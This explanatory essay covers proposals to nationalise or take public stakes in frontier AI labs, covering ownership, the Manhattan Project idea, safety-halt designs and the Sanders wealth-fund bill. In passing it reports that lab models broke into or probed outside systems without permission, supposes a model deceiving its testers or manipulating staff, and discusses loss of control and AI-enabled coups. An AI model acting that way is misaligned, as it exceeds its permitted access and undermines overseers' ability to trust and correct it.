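# Nationalising frontier AI: proposals for government control, the risk of concentrated state power, and the political obstacles

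## What nationalising frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Nationalising it means the government taking ownership of the companies that train it, usually called "labs", or of the chips and data centres they use. As of December 2026, the leading labs are American and privately owned.

Governments have taken over whole industries before. Between 1944 and 1946, France nationalised gas, electricity and coal, along with its four largest commercial banks and dozens of insurers (Euronews, 2026). The United States has never nationalised a frontier AI lab. For years, the possibility interested mainly AI safety researchers and some security officials. It gained wider public attention in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over military use of the company's models.

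### What a lab needs, and who owns it

A lab trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to improve its answers. These numbers, called the model weights, are the product of the lab's spending and are stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without training it again.

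Getting that far takes compute (the chips and data centres), skilled staff and a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The later figure is enough to supply roughly 1.5 million American homes. In 2025 the company used about half of its capacity for research and training and about half for serving its users.

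The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of five labs' compute, along with each lab's owners. The unit of compute is one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and the brackets show 90 per cent ranges. The shareholdings for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and date from October 2025. Those for Anthropic come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

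| Lab | Owners | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, other shareholders the rest | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

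OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (those four and Meta) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore get the weights, the contracts and perhaps the staff, but not the machines. To own the machines too, it would have to take them from some of the largest companies in the world.

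The government would also take on the companies' financial commitments. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Of the total, Anthropic owes at least $121 billion to Google by 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). But it also depends on outside capital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put its spring funding round at $122 billion, which has probably diluted the older holdings in the table.

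Staff are hard to nationalise because a government cannot own them. Researchers who dislike a new owner can resign and take much of their knowledge with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, where the state has far more power over companies than Washington does. A Chinese lab that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with priority access to state compute. There is no obvious reason why an American lab would be less vulnerable to such losses.

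### Three things in one word

When France nationalised electricity, it made three changes together: the state became the owner, gained the power to decide how the industry ran, and merged nearly all of about 200 generating companies, 100 transport firms and 1,150 distributors into one company, Électricité de France. The banks it nationalised also became state property, but they remained separate banks.

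People often conflate these changes when they argue about AI, so it helps to define some terms. *Nationalisation* means a government takes full or controlling ownership of a lab or its compute. *Soft nationalisation* means a government gains increasing control over labs that stay privately owned. A *single project* is one organisation doing all the frontier training in a country or an alliance, whoever owns it.

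A single project need not be run by the state. A private company could create one by buying out all its American rivals, and a government could own three labs and let them compete. But people who imagine a single project usually picture the government running it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a centralised "US National Project" that races to build advanced AI and to establish American control over its development worldwide. They list how such a project would absorb existing labs as an open research question.

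A government could also run different parts of a lab in different ways. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes splitting each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side, which would run like the national laboratories. The data centres would run like water or power utilities, with local or regional owners. The compute would be public property, but no single official would own all of it.

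### The decisions that matter

Control is easier to discuss as a set of specific decisions, which the Cairo Review argues the word "nationalization" tends to hide. Four of these decisions matter most for frontier AI.

- **Custody of the weights:** who holds the copies, who can open them, and who guards them against theft. For a lab that rents its data centres, this already involves the landlord.
- **Allocation of compute:** how much goes to training the next model, how much to safety research, how much to paying customers or to a government in a hurry. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of rival labs in which they have invested.
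- **Release:** whether a finished model goes out at all, when, and to whom. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that look after critical software.
- **Permitted uses:** what those with access may do with the model. Anthropic's own rules excluded mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and this was what it and the Pentagon fought over.

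The labs still mostly make these decisions themselves. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the standards for access to frontier models as fragmented and ad hoc, with governments trying to regain some influence. A government can take over one of these decisions and leave the other three to the labs. For instance, it could take charge of guarding the weights while the company continued to choose its customers.

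### Shares without votes, and a veto without shares

Buying half of Anthropic at the November price would cost a government around $750 billion. If it received Class N shares, the kind Amazon and Google hold, it would be entitled to half of whatever Anthropic paid out but would choose none of the directors. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but carry no vote except where the law requires one.

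Anthropic's founders could outvote a government that bought every ordinary share in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 per cent. The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

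Ownership and control are also separate at OpenAI. In October 2025 its non-profit foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft, but it appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time.

Some advocates of public shareholding want the state to have no say. Tech Policy Press published the argument that any government stake should sit in a ring-fenced public wealth fund, a state fund that holds company shares for the public's benefit, with its votes capped or suspended. This would let citizens share in the profits while keeping politicians from deciding what the models can output. Such a fund would be public ownership but not nationalisation in the sense given above, because the stake would give the state no control. States already invest in labs for the returns. GIC (2026), which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led a $30 billion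 funding round in Anthropic.

Shareholders without votes can still have leverage over a company if they supply it or sell its products. Anthropic leases its computing capacity from Amazon and Google, and it earned about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but adds that this is not evidence that they have used those rights to press the company. A government might well gain more influence over a lab by owning the data centres it uses than by owning its shares.

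A government can exert control over a frontier AI company without owning it. In 2026 the US government, which held no stake in Anthropic, had the company temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model, because officials believed someone had found a way round its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, they gave no public evidence, Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited, and Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm. It remained unclear afterwards who had the authority to decide.

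So a government with no shares could hold back a product that its maker considered ready, but this power does not let officials pick the directors, collect the profits or order the lab to train a different model. Stopping the release also left the number of labs unchanged, as buying half of Anthropic would have.

### Counting who must consent

Much of the dispute over nationalisation is about power concentration, which means that fewer people can make large decisions without the consent of others. One rough measure is the number of people who must agree before a large decision takes effect.

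An official who wanted to use a frontier model to search the whole population's private messages for disloyalty would need a lawyer to sign off, and might also need a judge's approval and the company board's agreement to the contract. The official would also depend on a much larger number of people to do the work, including engineers to build the system, operators to keep it running, and analysts to read its output. These workers would have no formal veto, but the programme would stall if enough of them refused, resigned or talked to a newspaper.

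If AI could do the jobs of the several hundred people who now carry out an official's orders, the official would no longer need their consent. The official would still need the consent of the lawyer, the judge and the board, and of whoever holds the weights and the compute. If the official could also dismiss the lawyer and ignore the judge, very few checks would remain. A model might be trained to refuse such orders, which would restore part of the check that staff provided, but the people who train it would decide what it refuses, and they may be few as well.

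This thinning out could start inside the labs. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over building better AI. A lab that managed this would depend less on its researchers, so they would have much less leverage in threatening to walk out.

Counting the people who must consent is a crude measure, because ten people whom one person can sack at will are closer to one consent than to ten. Requiring many people's consent also slows down decisions that ought to be quick. Governments have long dealt with that delay by presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which then justifies exceptional measures and leaves the decisions to fewer people. RUSI uses the term "securitisation" for this. It can reduce the number of people who must consent without any help from technology, and frontier AI is an easy subject to present in this way.

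The definition does not settle whether the state or a company is the more dangerous holder of such power. Nationalising a lab could increase the number of bodies with a say over it, if a legislature and the courts gained influence that they lack over a private board, or reduce that number if the lab answered to one office.

Some people want the government to lead a single project, so that one accountable body handles the most dangerous systems. Others, including Senator Bernie Sanders, want the public to own a share of the labs and their earnings. Critics of both proposals say government control would give a few officials too much power, and that the worst outcome would be an AI-enabled coup. Some observers think the debate shouldn't be about ownership, because Washington will get the control it wants through contracts, security rules and emergency orders. These groups disagree about whether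 a government project would face weaker checks than private labs do, whether merging the labs would help or hurt in the race with China, and whether the government could lawfully take over a lab and keep it working. They also disagree about how much of this voters want and elected officials would allow.

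## The case for a single government-led project

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for AI, modelled on the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure one, the idea reached the mainstream in June 2024. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, posted *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to follow soon after. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that the essays rely on a good deal of speculation and that Aschenbrenner had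 by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### What Aschenbrenner expected

The chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a prediction. Aschenbrenner thought no government that understood superintelligence would leave it to a start-up, any more than it would have left the atomic bomb to Uber.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the government to work with the labs in something like the way the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It might buy the labs or put their researchers on the military payroll, but he did not think it would need to. The cloud companies, the labs and the government would form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily, much as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.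 Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would be partners. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their superintelligence projects.

This would leave private companies with a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where they make parts but may never hold an assembled weapon. Aschenbrenner also wanted more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, which Congress and even the vice president did not know about. He suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

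He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that officials would start to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected the project to be running by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, might help to prompt the project, as might the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs.

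### How the forecast stands

Something close to the frightening demonstration has happened. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. In OpenAI's case, the systems included US and Australian government websites.

President Trump, who dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" that month, announced an "AI Force" and promised not to hinder the industry. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. It does not create a government-led project, and the companies still train their own models.

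The spying scare Aschenbrenner predicted also came, in a different form. In June 2026 witnesses told a House committee that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say this led to a push in Congress for investigations and stricter export controls. But Nvidia mainly sells chips, so the affair was not quite the infiltration of a lab he had in mind.

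The alarm therefore arose about when he predicted, but it has not yet led to the outcome he expected. In October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as far from consensus on the government's role in AI. The new Democratic majorities elected in November had not even decided whether to set up a special committee on the subject.

Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove right, because his window for the start of the project runs to 2028. He also expected the government to act late and clumsily, as it did early in the Covid pandemic. The mayor of New York was still playing down the danger around the start of March 2020, yet within a few weeks the whole country had shut down. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the American committee in charge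 ignored a British report on the bomb for months. These precedents make the present inaction weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast. They also make the forecast hard to test before 2028, because almost any delay until then is consistent with it.

### The commission's version

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took up the idea five months after Aschenbrenner published. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. All 12 commissioners voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

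The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is different from the first and close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. The recommendation gives no timeline for either.

Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority the government can attach to an order. A supplier without enough chips for every customer has to fill DX orders first.

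Neither measure would merge the labs or stop private training. Congress could fully follow the recommendation by paying five competing companies. People often cite the commission in support of a single project, but that support comes mostly from the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

The commission's later advice has ranged more widely. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commission wanted a sweeping initiative to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology and AI. In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commissioners proposed centralising the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlighted from the November 2026 report concern security checks on Chinese models used in sensitive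 American settings and limits on chip exports.

Leading in the training of frontier models may not be enough to stay ahead of China. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC research paper, warns that China could build an advantage by using open models across its factories and collecting the resulting data, even if the United States successfully restricted the computing power available for training.

### Spies and the chain of command

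The security argument starts from the risk that Chinese agents could steal the weights of an American superintelligence, giving China the same system without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them.

Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand China's intelligence services if they made stealing its model weights their top priority. He thinks only the government could provide the necessary security, which includes strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, rooms built for classified work, and physical protection for the data centres. In his view, security alone is enough to justify a government-led project.

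His argument about China builds on this one. If the secrets were safe, the project could bring together the best Western researchers and every available chip, move faster than separate labs and open a clear lead. The United States could then use that lead to defend itself against new weapons and to stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence. People disagree about whether merging the labs would speed up the work.

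Aschenbrenner's other national-security argument is that a lab's chief executive should not command superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first. Once AI has replaced most lab employees, he writes, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without their help. Critics see a similar danger in giving government officials control of the technology.

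He answers that constitutions, courts and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. He also points out that the American military could already seize power if it chose to, and that nobody proposes to restrain it by giving private companies nuclear arsenals.

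The need for funding is a weaker reason for a government project than it once seemed. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are about 70 per cent of that amount. Private investors are already paying for AI on the scale of those programmes, so the case for a single project now depends much more on security, command and safety.

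### Rivals, pauses and stolen weights

Suppose one of five competing labs is halfway through training a new model when it finds signs that the model is deceiving its testers. If the lab stops for three months to investigate, the other four may overtake it and win its customers. One of them may also build an equally dangerous model. The lab therefore has a reason to carry on even if its leaders are worried.

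Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a government project could remove this pressure by setting one list of danger signs that would halt work, with no domestic competitor to gain from ignoring it. She does not say whether the government should create such a project, only how to make one less dangerous. Her evidence about the labs comes from their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. The labs also tested for danger at different intervals. OpenAI's policy required new tests whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional chips.)

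The events of September 2026 support part of this argument. According to The New York Times, OpenAI staff warned that the company supervised its model testing poorly, and executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, OpenAI's Sam Altman matched his commitment, but the heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea without making similar commitments. Four paying subscribers then sued the companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. A single project would have no domestic competitors to coordinate with.

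But OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month and announced that it would not release its newest one. So a private lab can stop while its rivals continue, at least after an embarrassing incident with its own systems. Advocates of a single project can fairly say that such a pause depends on one company's judgement and does not bind the others.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government project would monitor and halt training. The technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each predetermined increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Any technical employee who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep this colleague away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

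An employee who ordered a halt would have to justify it, perhaps within an hour, to the audit and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Because giving so many people this power makes sabotage easier, only a short pause could go ahead without senior approval.

The developers would also have to stop at fixed points, even if nobody had raised an alarm. They would stop before training, after its first main phase, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or computing power. Each time, they would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to go on. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse does not think that anyone could yet write a full safety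 case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

Secure weights also matter for safety. A project might spend months making its model safe, but a thief could run a stolen copy without the same precautions. Aschenbrenner argues that if a lab cannot protect its weights, safety depends on whatever precautions China or North Korea chooses to take.

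Barnett and Scher oppose a national project but accept several of these points. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In their analysis, a national project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models. It could also lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for caution. If the government later decided to stop frontier development altogether, it would have fewer developers to deal with.

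They still judge a national project unfavourably overall. They think it would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low compared with today's light regulation, but that the risk of losing control of AI would stay high and the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule would rise from medium to high. They expect the project to rush because its purpose would be to win a race, and they think announcing it could push China to race harder or sabotage it.

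The main difficulty with the safety argument is that a merger would remove domestic competitors but not China, and fear of China is the most likely reason for the government to start the project. The project's leaders could pause, but they would have a strong motive to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this problem. She wants the leaders to be ready from the beginning to give up the goal of building AGI quickly, and she proposes a separate effort to develop ways of verifying that countries comply with an AI treaty. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project whose leaders found its strategy too dangerous could switch to designing the technology for enforcing a halt.

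### Ending private training without buying a lab

A government could bring all frontier training into one project without taking ownership of any lab, because a few companies control the supply of chips that training depends on. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the US government might do this using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

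The president would begin by declaring the project necessary for national defence and requiring cloud companies to accept contracts to supply it. The Act also gives the president some authority over how the market distributes materials, services and facilities, which officials could use to put the project ahead of other customers. Most of these orders would go to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

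By Epoch AI's estimates, the five leading American labs were using computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the project took half of that, it would have about 3.1 million, roughly three-quarters more than OpenAI's entire fleet. If OpenAI lost the half of its capacity that it uses for research and training, and kept serving customers with the rest, it would have no computing power left to train a new model.

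The government would then invite the labs to join. Barnett and Scher list possible inducements, including payment, help with security, more compute, better data, less bureaucracy and appeals to patriotism. They also list legal compulsion. A lab could become a contractor, lend its researchers to the joint venture or license its weights. It could also refuse, but it would struggle to attract investors or ambitious researchers once it could no longer build a competitive model.

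At that point, private frontier training would have ended in practice. Anthropic's shareholders would still own the company, and it could sell access to its existing models and build products on them, but it could not train new frontier models. In Aschenbrenner's version, companies would later be free to develop civilian uses of superintelligence, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

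A lab could get around this method by turning away paying customers and using their share of the chips for training, so officials would have to limit large training runs directly or keep requisitioning more capacity. A company might also try to train abroad, since American technology firms have been planning data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Act also may not authorise this method. Hastings-Woodhouse says that a literal reading appears to allow it, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

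Barnett and Scher write that a partnership meant only to preserve the American lead could become a fully nationalised project if the government decided to seek a decisive military advantage.

### The Genesis Mission

The official programme closest to a single government-led project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's focus is science.

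The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and the government's large scientific datasets. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents that propose hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

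The leading labs take part as partners. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies continued to compete and to train their own frontier models. The order does not make AGI the goal or give the department control over the labs' weights or product releases.

A president who wanted to turn the Genesis Mission into a single project would have to add priority access to the cloud companies' chips and a way to stop the labs from training frontier models on the remaining chips.

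## The case for public ownership of the labs

Aschenbrenner and the USCC wanted the government to step in to help the United States win the AI race. Another group is concerned with who owns the labs now. They think AI is making a few companies and their founders enormously rich and powerful, and that the public should have a share of both the money and the power.

Proposals for public ownership differ in how much control and how much of the financial returns they would give the public. Under some, the government would hold shares and collect the returns while the companies operated as before. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to have voting rights as well. Others want the government to run the labs itself.

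### Who paid for the training data

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an essay for The New York Times, bases his argument partly on how the models were trained. Companies used books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations from millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this shared material to oil. Norway put its oil money into a state fund now worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its own fund. Sanders thinks the public has at least as good a claim on AI as on oil.

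One weakness in the comparison is that Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled the oil, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The US government does not own the novels and newspaper articles in the training data. If the labs took these works wrongly, they owe the authors, but Sanders's plan would pay authors the same as everyone else. Authors outside the United States would get nothing, even though he describes AI as built on the knowledge of humanity.

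His other argument, about power, holds up better because it doesn't depend on the data. According to a summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans, whom it calls AI oligarchs, have more than $2.9 trillion between them, which is more than the poorest 59 per cent of households combined. Some of this money came from other businesses, such as Elon Musk's cars and rockets, so the figure overstates AI's contribution so far. But the stock market has also become concentrated in a few companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that eight technology companies with large AI businesses account for more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

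The way the labs make decisions is more direct evidence of power than wealth is. Anthropic's seven founders control just over half of its general vote through a single share. At OpenAI, executives reportedly disregarded staff warnings about model testing. People who might lose their jobs to these systems have no vote at either company. If AI takes over more of the labs' own work, the founders will need the consent of fewer employees. Public votes would give a say to some people whom the founders could not fire.

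### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of every class, and the Treasury would put its shares into a public wealth fund.

A company has to double its share count to hand over half of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more for the Treasury. The existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. An investor whose 10 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth $150 billion at its November valuation would be left with 5 per cent, worth $75 billion.

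The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, or large AI models (those that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train). Nvidia would owe half its shares, and so would the data centre businesses of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The bill would give the government half of the businesses that own the computers used for AI, which a takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic alone would not do.

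Companies that do more than AI would have 90 days to split in two. Google would have to separate its AI business from its search engine, with no shared directors or officers and no joint ventures between the halves. Read literally, the same rules would stop Amazon from owning shares in Anthropic, because Amazon is also a retailer. Sanders concedes in his essay that companies with other businesses besides AI are a complicated case, and 90 days looks very short for breaking up some of the largest companies in the world.

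A seven-member body called the Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years after leaving the commission.

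The commission would also place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue those goals even at the expense of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

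Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care, education and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the payments would start at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. That matches 5 per cent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. Half of Anthropic at its November price would be only about a tenth of the $7 trillion. Most of the money would have to come from the chip and cloud companies.

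The source of the cash is less clear. The fund would hold shares, and under the bill no payment can force it to sell them. If it sold none, the companies would have to pay $350 billion a year in dividends to the fund and the same amount to their other shareholders. That total of $700 billion is more than the roughly $600 billion that the Congressional Research Service expects companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026. So the $1,000 payments would probably depend on selling shares, which would reduce the public's votes over time, or on waiting until the companies spend less.

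In August 2026, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

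### Half a company, with votes and without

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has 100 shares, each with one vote. Its board has six directors and decides by majority. Under the bill, it issues 100 new shares to the fund. Each share falls in value from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the fund's half is worth $500 billion.

If the fund's shares carry votes, it can block any decision that needs more than half of the shareholders' votes, such as selling the company or merging it with a rival. If it also fills three of the six board seats, its directors can block managers' proposals to release a model that worries its testers or to sign a contract to scan people's private messages. They can also refuse to pass next year's compute budget until more of it goes to safety research.

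But they can't make the lab do much. They would need a fourth vote from a private director to dismiss the chief executive, train a different model or move the weights to a government site. They can block large decisions, but only those brought to the board. If the managers release a model without asking the board, a three-to-three split afterwards may leave it on the market.

If the shares carry no votes, the fund owns $500 billion of stock and receives half of any dividends, and half of the proceeds if someone buys the company. But the private shareholders' directors still control the weights, compute, releases and permitted uses.

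The calculation changes when the lab needs more money, as frontier labs often do. Sanders calls his tax "one-time", but his bill requires a company that issues more shares to investors or staff to issue an equal number to the fund. If the imaginary lab raised $100 billion by selling new shares, its new investors would get shares worth $100 billion, and the fund would gain $50 billion at the expense of the older private shareholders. That would seriously deter labs from raising money, whether or not the public's shares carried votes.

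Real labs also have more complicated governance than the example. At Anthropic, the fund would receive half of the ordinary shares and, on a literal reading, a second special share to match the founders' one. The fund would then hold half of the general vote, but it would help choose the trust's four directors only if the trust's power comes from a class of shares. The same question matters even more at OpenAI, where the foundation appoints every director. Sanders's essay promised the public "equal representation" on each board, but the bill provides only as many seats as the fund can win with its shares.

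### Intel, Trump and OpenAI's offer

President Trump's precedent for taking stakes in AI companies is Intel, the American chipmaker. The government paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9 per cent stake in August 2025, according to Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the stake was worth more than $50 billion eight months later, a paper gain of over $41 billion. Trump told Fortune magazine that he should have asked for more.

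On 5 June 2026 a reporter asked him whether the government might take stakes in AI companies too. He brought up Intel, then described a "concept" in which "pieces could be given to the American public", making it a partner in the companies. He said people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Asked whether there would be dividends, he said "We'll see".

Several reports, including Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), said Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company. The transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), is vaguer. A reporter listed companies while asking who would attend a White House meeting, and Trump answered "All of them".

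OpenAI and Anthropic had also proposed public stakes in AI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had pitched a government stake before Sanders went public with his plan. OpenAI proposed donating shares to a public wealth fund. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each of the leading AI companies to give a 5 per cent stake. Anthropic had proposed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, but *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake in Anthropic itself.

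The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details by July. When TIME (2026) interviewed Trump on 28 September, he ruled out nationalising the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026). There was no public sign of a deal by early December.

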